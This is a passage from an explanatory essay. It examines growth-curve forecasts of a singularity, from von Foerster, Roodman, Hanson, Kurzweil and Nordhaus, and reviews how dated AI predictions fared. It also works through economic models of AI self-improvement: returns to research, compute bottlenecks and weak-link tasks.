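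But the growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since halved, according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The formula predicted growth of only 1.7% in 1968 but 2.1% by 1980, when actual growth was lower. Population stayed above the formula's curve for another decade or so because it had started above it. This lag probably explains why writers disagree about when the formula stopped fitting. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* says the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says the late 1970s.

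The curve stopped fitting because people had fewer children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, IBTimes UK reports. For most of history, Roodman writes, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people, who then had more ideas. In the last century, new wealth went into higher living standards instead, while families shrank. One link in the feedback loop had changed, and nothing in two thousand years of population figures had indicated that it would.

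Von Foerster's prediction failed because it assumed that the population growth rate would keep rising. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) wrongly attributes the failure to an assumption of exponential growth. Exponential growth at a constant 1.5% a year, the rate the formula gives for 1960, would have produced a population of about 7.3 billion in 2020, fairly close to the real figure.

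Later fits have changed the predicted date without making it more certain. Yakovenko found that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 fits the years from 1700 to 2000 well, but that a much slower curve fits the centuries before. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. They had tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all of which Yakovenko considers compatible with a simple hyperbola. If so, their data could not fix the date to within twenty years.

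Yakovenko predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. That forecast may fail sooner than von Foerster's did, since the United Nations estimates that population had reached about 8.2 billion in 2025 and expects it to keep growing until the 2080s.

An infinity may also come from a mathematical shortcut. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola by simplifying a more general growth equation. The simplification is valid only while the feedback is weak, but the feedback is strong near the predicted date, so the simplified equation no longer applies where it produces the infinity.

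### Roodman's model of world output

People who still find these curves impressive usually look at economic output, since it measures the capacity to innovate better than population does. Its growth has also slowed less than population growth. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* fitted world output from the year 1 to 1973 with a hyperbola steeper than the one for population.

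David Roodman did the most careful work of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His series for world output starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward. He estimated how strongly growth rises with size, then ran the model thousands of times from 2019 onwards. In half the runs, output became infinite by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The chance of it never becoming infinite was about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still gives 2047 as the median year.

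The tiny probability holds only if the equation is right and remains right, which is the point in dispute.

The curve has some basis in economics. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If the economy then invests at the same rate, it adds 4 units to each input, which triples them from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth accelerates because technology makes the other inputs more productive, and the extra output funds more technology. Standard models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes.

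Roodman tested his model against historical data and reported where it failed. Fitted only to earlier data, it underestimated the size of the economy in 1820, 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The straight line through the data in his charts puts output at $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion in 2046. On a line of that shape, yearly growth is roughly 1.8 divided by the number of years left before 2047, or more than 6% in 2019 and over 8% in 2026. The world economy has been growing at about 3%, though a later burst of growth could still close the gap. Population growth fell behind von Foerster's curve in much the same way in the 1970s.

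Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite either. New inventions take time to spread, and those delays alone would keep output finite, though it could still become "stupendously big". When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the long-run path is unstable and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion, which is a much weaker claim than a date in 2047 but a better supported one.

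### How good are the ancient figures?

These curves appeal partly because the date they predict seems so stable. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* imagines an ancient Egyptian economist drawing the line and finding that it already pointed to around the early 21st century. Von Foerster and his colleagues similarly claimed that Charlemagne could have got within 300 years of the right date, and Napoleon within 30.

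These imaginary forecasters would be using modern guesses about their own times. Ben Garfinkel reviewed the sources in 2020 for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found most of the figures for premodern times extremely unreliable. For example, the economist Michael Kremer's influential 1993 paper used population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE that seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thought a single jump from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well.

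Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with him that the estimates for the year 1 are too poor to use. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for that year is enough to remove the apparent acceleration between the period before it and the 1,500 years after. But Christiano thought this hardly affected the question. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and an explanation based on separate jumps needs more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

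Roodman added in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output. Roodman's own estimate of *B* is about 0.55, and any value above zero still leads to infinity. He was open to growth accelerating in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all over. This position seems right, because the record shows at least one large acceleration, but the figures are too poor to show whether it belonged to a series.

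In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, then Roodman's colleague, offered a reason why growth has not sped up since 1880. In the models he finds most plausible, ideas become harder to find, so steady growth requires an ever larger population, and growth can accelerate only if greater output also produces more people. Richer societies now have fewer children, so greater output no longer has this effect. The question is whether AI could restore the acceleration by turning money directly into more researchers.

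Recent growth may not even be exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity in many countries and periods tends to rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If that continued, the percentage growth rate would slowly decline. A straight line, an exponential or a hyperbola may fit best, depending on the period and the quantity studied.

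### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, proposed the best-known alternative to a single curve. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) modelled two million years of world output as a series of eras, each growing exponentially at its own steady rate. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, according to the rounded figures in his later post *The Great Cycle Rule*. Each era multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one began.

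Growth by a factor of a few hundred takes about eight doublings, or some 120 years at the industrial rate. By that pattern, a new era is due fairly soon. Hanson took the figures as weak evidence that one would begin within a century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

This method gives only a loose prediction. In rounded figures, the economy grew 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and 67 times faster under industry than under farming. The next era's doubling time would be about three weeks if it repeats the first jump and nearly three months if it repeats the second. Each estimate rests on a single transition, and two transitions are hardly enough to establish a rule. The eras also overlap with familiar historical periods, and Christiano suspected that this folk history was the main reason for taking the model seriously.

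Hanson's eras and Roodman's curve give different forecasts for the near future. As AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out, the eras imply slower growth while the industrial era lasts, perhaps followed by a sudden change to much faster growth. Slow growth today therefore counts against Roodman's curve but not against Hanson's model, which would give little warning of the change. Hanson's model also doesn't specify what the next era will consist of. Machines that do research are an obvious candidate, but the model can't confirm it.

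### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil used another kind of curve. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted how much computing $1,000 could buy over roughly a century, through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. When one technology reached its limits, another took over and the trend continued. He also thought the exponential rate itself was slowly rising. This "double exponential" speeds up for ever, but unlike a hyperbola it never reaches infinity.

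Kurzweil's date of 2045 is therefore when a smooth curve crosses a threshold he chose. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, and that of ten billion brains at 10<sup>26</sup>. He expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, the machines it added each year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. He considered this change profound enough to call it the Singularity. A threshold of a thousand times would have given an earlier date on the same curve.

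The computing trend is well supported. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. The argument is weaker when it treats calculations as intelligence, since a machine with a thousand times the capacity need not be a thousand times better at research.

Kurzweil also plotted the gaps between major events, from the origin of life to the computer, and found that they shrink steadily towards the present. Critics object that people remember the recent past in more detail. A list that includes both the first cells and the personal computer will show shrinking gaps whether or not change has accelerated.

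It is easy to go wrong when extrapolating even a good trend, as Nordhaus's own work shows. In a January 2017 draft, he wrote that the fastest supercomputer ran at 93 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 2016, that speeds were growing by 82% a year, and that they would reach 10<sup>18</sup> by 2017. At that rate, they would take four years to reach 10<sup>18</sup>, getting there in 2020. The first machine to pass that mark on the standard ranking did so in 2022.

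### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, asked what economic statistics would show if a singularity were approaching. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year. He argues that cheap computing is not enough, because the economy also needs labour, energy and materials. Growth takes off only if computers and software can replace those things easily enough. His main simulation assumes that they can, and that the technology improves by a steady 10% a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then soars after about 70 years.

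He looked for six signs of this in American data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015. Three were absent. Productivity growth had slowed since the 1950s, capital was not growing faster than output, and there was no hidden surge of productivity in industries that use information technology. The evidence on how easily capital replaces labour was ambiguous. The last two were weakly present, as capital's share of income was rising and information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock. Since 2000, capital's share had risen by about half a percentage point a year. At that pace, by about 2100 it would rise from around 40% to 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and published the final version of the article in 2021.

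His method is better than extending a single curve because it starts from a mechanism and looks for its effects. But projecting capital's share in a straight line is an odd way to date an event whose main feature is acceleration. The mechanism also differs from Good's, since machines in Nordhaus's model replace workers but don't become better at improving machines. Hanson remarks in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. A software feedback loop could run inside a few AI companies for some time before it altered national statistics, so these tests would detect an intelligence explosion late. They are much better suited to checking claims that AI has already transformed the economy.

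### Dated predictions that have come due

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century, but no one did. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and by 1985 they still could not.

Nordhaus quotes a second forecast from the same book, in which Simon expected computers to bring a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". This forecast held up well, but Nordhaus points out that it doesn't fit with the first, since machines that could do everything people do would probably have made productivity rise sharply.

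Vinge made two dated predictions in his 1993 paper, and people tend to remember the more cautious one. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still a few years away. He also wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but few people would say they existed by 2023.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is still open too, and it is easier to judge than most. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by then, under agreed rules that have judges question each candidate for two hours. But the test measures the ability to hold a conversation, not to do AI research, so a win for Kurzweil would not be evidence for the 2045 date.

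*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, makes unusually specific predictions. In the scenario, AI assistants make a company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 than it would be without them. AI systems outdo the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. In February 2026 the authors graded the predictions that had come due. They found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on time.

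If that ratio held, superhuman programming would take about 35 months instead of 23 and arrive in spring 2028. A constant ratio is a doubtful assumption, though, because progress speeds up in the scenario. The authors have also revised their own forecasts. In late 2025 their new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than their old one had, and in spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier. It's good practice to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but shifts of years within a few months suggest that readers should give the exact date little weight.

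Sceptics' predictions have been as far off. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

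Famous predictions like these are mostly misses, so they can't be used to calculate anyone's error rate. The sceptics' dates were too late for particular tasks with clear scoring, while Good and Simon's were too early for machines that could do everything. Someone could make both mistakes at once, by expecting a machine to take longer to win at Go than it does and overestimating how much will follow from the win.

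### Announcements that it has begun

Some people now say the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, wrote on X, "We have entered the Singularity".

Altman describes progress as a smooth exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential looks this way from every point, in 1925 as much as in 2025, so the curve gives no reason to date the start of the takeoff to any particular time. To make his claim testable, he would have to state an acceleration factor and say whether progress would continue at the same pace if spending on computing stopped growing.

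Some of his claims are more definite. He expected systems that can "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and perhaps robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027. Even if both arrive on time, they would not show that AI is speeding up AI research. He also mentioned scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive, which an experiment could check.

Musk's sentence has at least three possible meanings. If he meant Nordhaus's economic singularity, he was wrong, since world growth in 2026 is far below 20%. If he meant Vinge's prediction horizon, AI forecasts made in January 2026 should turn out much worse than earlier forecasts that looked equally far ahead, and anyone who kept a record could check. If he meant that machines had become more intelligent than people, then by his own estimate it had not happened yet, because later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos,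 he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of the year or in 2027.

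## Economic models of the feedback loop

Economists who study AI model the causes of growth, which growth curves don't explain. They specify what research needs and what it produces, feed the results back into the research, and work out whether the process speeds up or dies away. Their answers range from a singularity within six years to an explosion that nobody would detect before 2100. Most of that difference comes from a few assumptions, and readers can usually tell which one determined the result.

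### The research equation

Many of the models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones, now at Stanford, published in 1995 to describe innovation across an economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, applies it to AI. In a slightly more general form, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, *A* doubles. Measured by the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
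- d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* is rising at a given moment.
- *R* is research input, which for now means the number of researchers.
- *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
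- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, the same researchers keep raising efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.3, that percentage falls by about a fifth each time efficiency doubles, and if it is 0.75, by about two-fifths.

If ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, a research staff of fixed size makes slower and slower progress. The staff has to grow to keep efficiency doubling at regular intervals. With λ at 0.6, it must grow by 41% for every doubling if β is 0.3, and by 138% if β is 0.75.

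The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or *r*, measures this. It is 2 in the first example, where efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of research input, and 0.8 in the second.

### When the researchers are software

Suppose that AI now does all the research, and the company buys no more chips. *R* becomes the number of AI researchers that those chips can run. If doubling efficiency lets them run twice as many, *R* is proportional to *A*, and *A* can take its place in the equation (with the constant adjusted):

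d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup> = *c* × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *c* × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is less than 1, the rate falls as *A* rises.

Each doubling of efficiency supplies 100% more researchers. The company needs only 41% more to keep up the pace when β is 0.3, so the pace increases, but it needs 138% more when β is 0.75, so the pace falls. Each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6, that is about 0.81 times as long when β is 0.3 and 1.11 times as long when β is 0.75. The table gives the results in months, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

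| Doubling | Time taken, β = 0.3 | Total so far | Time taken, β = 0.75 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.7 | 21.7 | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| 5th | 5.2 | 41 | 18 | 75 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 56 | 31 | 200 |
| 20th | 0.2 | 63 | 87 | 767 |

With β at 0.3, the doubling times never total more than 12/(1 − 0.812), or about 64 months, however many doublings you include. With β at 0.75 there is no such limit, and 20 doublings take almost 64 years. But the two loops complete their second doubling less than four months apart.

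The constant *c* does not affect whether the loop speeds up or slows down. If research were ten times as productive from the start, every time in the table would be a tenth as long, but the doublings with β at 0.75 would still get longer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a similar model and likewise concludes that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. The paper also extends its model to several companies and finds that if they share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even when no single company is.

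The step from *R* to *A* is convenient, but it treats efficiency in training models and efficiency in running them as the same thing. More efficient training doesn't necessarily let the same chips run more copies of a model. It may instead produce a more capable model, and then *r* depends on how much more research that model does than several weaker ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the two in an appendix and finds that improvements in running models can push the whole system over the threshold even if training improvements alone fall short.

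### Why the equation reaches infinity

With β at 0.3, efficiency becomes infinite in month 64, as population does in November 2026 in von Foerster's hyperbolic formula. The equation has no ceiling on efficiency and no minimum time for a piece of research, so the thirtieth doubling takes less than a day. An infinite *A* would mean that a fixed set of chips was running infinitely many researchers, each using no computing power.

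Physical limits would stop the process well before then. A chip performs a finite number of operations a second, every operation uses energy and gives off heat, and any piece of research must need some minimum number of operations, though nobody knows how many. Time would probably become a constraint sooner. The eighth doubling, which begins just over four years in, would take 2.8 months, and training a leading model now takes about three months. Better algorithms might shorten training, but researchers would still have to wait for results before they knew what to try next.

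λ and β could also change over time, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* allows for rising difficulty to end a period of self-amplification. Suppose β rose from 0.3 to 0.75 after the tenth doubling, when efficiency would be about 1,000 times its starting level. Each later doubling would take longer than the one before, but the next ten would still take only about two and a half years in total, because progress would already be so fast when the slowdown began. An eventual slowdown is therefore not very reassuring unless you know when it would begin.

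### The case for an explosion from software alone

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case for this kind of loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper focused on estimating the returns to software research, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Eth and Davidson argued that these returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI can do all AI research. They judged an explosion plausible, and it wouldn't require new factories or larger budgets.

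Eth and Davidson's argument depends on full automation. Cunningham and his co-authors cite them among the studies that found that existing software ideas do not, on their own, make new ones easy enough to find for growth to accelerate. Better AI must also add to the research effort. Eth and Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on *r* being above 1 after machines have replaced people, and on compute not limiting the machines' research.

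Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen next with compute held fixed. Besides *r*, the results depend on how much progress speeds up when companies first deploy the automated researchers, and on how far software is from its effective limits. In the example with β at 0.3, cutting the first doubling from 12 months to three would cut the total from 64 months to 16, but a loop with *r* below 1 would still not accelerate. The distance to the limits determines how many doublings are possible before progress stops. The simulation also allows for diminishing returns to running many researchers in parallel, which λ represents in the equation.

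### What happens if research also needs compute

In the worked cases, chips matter only because they run the AI researchers. But AI research also uses a lot of computing power for experiments, and extra researchers may have little to do if they can't test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute.

Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs count equally. The usual formula then becomes:

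research input = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

If labour and compute both start at 1, research input is also 1. With ten times the labour, 1/labour falls to 0.1 and research input rises to 1.82. With 1,000 times the labour, it reaches 1.998. As labour grows without limit, 1/labour approaches 0 and research input approaches 2, so without more compute, no number of researchers could do more than twice as much research as the original staff. Doubling the compute would raise this ceiling to 4.

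This would stop the explosion in the example with β at 0.3. Research input could at most double, and with λ at 0.6 that would make progress about 1.5 times as fast. After that the input would hardly change, and each doubling of efficiency would take about 23% longer than the last because the work would keep getting harder.

The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.8, unlimited labour would multiply research input by 16, and at 0.9 by 512, which would leave room for an enormous acceleration before the ceiling mattered. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. A sceptic therefore has to show that the elasticity is well below 1, not just that labour and compute are complements, because otherwise the explosion may be over by the time compute limits it. Better algorithms would also raise the ceiling if they let the same chips run more useful experiments.

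Cunningham and his co-authors show that the same kind of limit can arise inside an AI system. If training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, just as Thorstad's algorithm could run at most ten times faster. They call the result a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have low limits of their own. If the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double.

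Compute could hold back progress in another way if the best algorithms work well only at large scale. In an extreme case that the economists model, capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising efficiency to 1,000 changes nothing, but raising compute to 1,000 as well brings capability to a million. The economists cite evidence that past progress did favour large training runs, but they caution against relying on it too much. Companies may have found large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips every year, and a company that couldn't buy more would have a reason to look for methods that suit small training runs.

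### Tasks that resist automation

You can extend the arithmetic from two inputs to a long list of tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) draw on "cost disease", an observation by the economist William Baumol. Factories keep producing more per worker, while a string quartet needs the same four players for the same length of time, so live music becomes more and more expensive by comparison. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

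In their chapter, Aghion and colleagues consider AI's use in producing both goods and ideas. On the production of ideas, they note that some observers expect rapid self-improvement to lead to unbounded growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats their work as a foundation of the field and says they derived conditions under which automation could produce such growth. Whether it does depends largely on whether machines can perform every essential task.

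An example shows how much the last few tasks matter. Suppose again that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so tasks substitute poorly for one another, and that machines can do unlimited amounts of any task they take over.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if people stay at their old tasks | Output if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
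| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

If machines of unlimited ability take over half of all tasks, output rises by a factor of two to four. Raising their share from 90% to 99% multiplies output by 10 to 100. This is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the "weak links". He applies this to research as well, because a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but he doesn't think they make it safer, since someone who misuses AI to break one link, such as the financial system, could do a great deal of damage.

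In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since tried to add a timeline to the argument. They estimate that automation contributed around half of past US growth, according to the talk summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They also find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people on any given task. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from workers who improve slowly to machines that improve quickly, so the gains take time to build up. A machine that matches a person when it takes over a task, and then gains 3% a year on them, needs about 23 years to become twice as good.

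*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's results as of March 2026. In these results, AI raises output 4% by 2040, presumably compared with a world without it, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. These figures depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks and how quickly they then improve. One key assumption, stated in Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026, is that the tasks firms automate next are on average those with the highest labour costs.

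With faster improvement, the same model produces much higher growth. In a scenario that Jones and Tonetti call "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The post itself forecasts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Even 13% would be more than four times the recent growth rate of the world economy. The weak-links argument is persuasive about why growth needn't explode as soon as machines become very good at some tasks, but it is less persuasive as a forecast, because the pace it assumes comes from a period when no machine could do research.

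### Loops that run through chips and money

A software feedback loop too weak to sustain itself might still keep going with outside help, because better AI can design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023 as *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was an early attempt to include these effects. As *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* points out, it covers chip research and rising spending on compute as well as algorithms. It also lets AI take over research gradually, so progress can speed up well before machines do everything. The length of the takeoff depends heavily on how long AI takes to go from doing some of the work to doing all of it.

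*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more formal model with two feedback loops: a technological one, in which advances in one field of research help the others, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automated software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

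That is a striking result for so little automation outside software, but the simulation assumes that AI can do all the software research, which is the most disputed part, and does not estimate when that will happen. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if machines take over tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti would probably accept that condition but deny that automation will be so quick. The choice between "within six years" and "after 2100" therefore depends more on how fast weak links disappear than on whether they exist.

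It also depends on what is supposed to grow explosively. Trammell and Korinek review the economics of AI that can do essentially all work. They conclude that automating production alone would raise economic growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would bring this faster growth sooner, but might not be enough to cause it by itself.

### A first attempt with current numbers

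Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether today's loop is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Their main calculation leaves out feedback loops that run through money, partly because these would be slower. They then get the strength of the software loop by multiplying *r* by the rise in capability that greater efficiency brings and by the rise in research effort that greater capability brings. In the worked cases above, the last two quantities cancelled out because doubling efficiency doubled the number of researchers.

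They set *r* at 1, since efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On Epoch's data, gaining one point requires efficiency to improve by a little over 15%. With *r* at 1, research effort must also rise by about 15% per point to keep the pace steady. Acceleration sustains itself if each new model raises research effort by more than that. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than 15% more productive.

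When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. The economists therefore estimate a gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and gains on people's own tasks usually overstate the effect on research as a whole. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

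This reading of thin data is reasonable, but its conclusion is fragile. An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If each of the first eight points had raised research effort by 3%, and each of the last eight by 15%, the total increase would still be roughly fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't match the 16 points exactly.

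The value of *r* matters even more. The paper lists one estimate in which efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%. The estimated 9% uplift would then exceed the threshold, which would reverse the conclusion.

Adding the economic loops also makes the threshold easier to reach. Under the paper's fuller condition, the acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the software, money and data loops add up to more than 1. With a 9% gain per point, the software loop contributes about 0.6. The other loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4, and according to the paper, there is little direct evidence of how much economic output rises as AI becomes more capable.

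In a METR research note, *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They would like AI companies to publish more of the missing figures, such as how research budgets divide between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

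Even a loop that passed the threshold might improve only some abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The software loop needs only the narrow capabilities to improve, and these are likely to be strongest where a machine can check its own answers, as in programming and parts of mathematics. If broad capabilities depend on data that is slow to collect, gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate for some time without much effect on economic output. In that case, a real and rapid rise in coding scores would not show that machines were improving equally fast at everything else.

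## Measured returns to research, and possible bottlenecks

Most results in these economic models depend on the returns to research, *r*, and the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Researchers can't observe either directly, so they infer them from how fast a technology improved, how much effort went into it and how companies divided their budgets. For software, some estimates of *r* are below 1 and some are above, and the main attempt to measure the elasticity produced two opposite answers.

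### Returns in chips, chess and other software

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth that research produced with the number of researchers across many industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, research effort was rising and each researcher was contributing less growth. Chip density, their best-known example, kept doubling about every two years, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That means research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the work.

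Thorstad used this finding against Bostrom, but the same figures imply high returns. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so *r* was about 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while *r* stays far above 1. These high returns didn't start a feedback loop in the chip industry because people did the research, and denser chips didn't increase the number of researchers.

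A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating steady exponential growth as normal. After about 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it would be expected to take more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but doublings are the right unit for self-improvement, because each doubling of efficiency could let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.

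Software is a closer comparison than chips. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated the returns to research for five kinds of software. Their best data came from the chess engine Stockfish, for which they estimated *r* at 0.825, so doubling the research input multiplied efficiency by about 1.8. For the other four, they give ranges with a 90% probability of containing the true value. The table's last column shows what each figure would mean for a loop in which AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, with λ at 0.6 as in the earlier worked cases.

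| Software | *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 1.09 times |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.09 to 0.78 times |
| Reinforcement learning (how few attempts a system needs to learn) | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.63 to 0.74 times |
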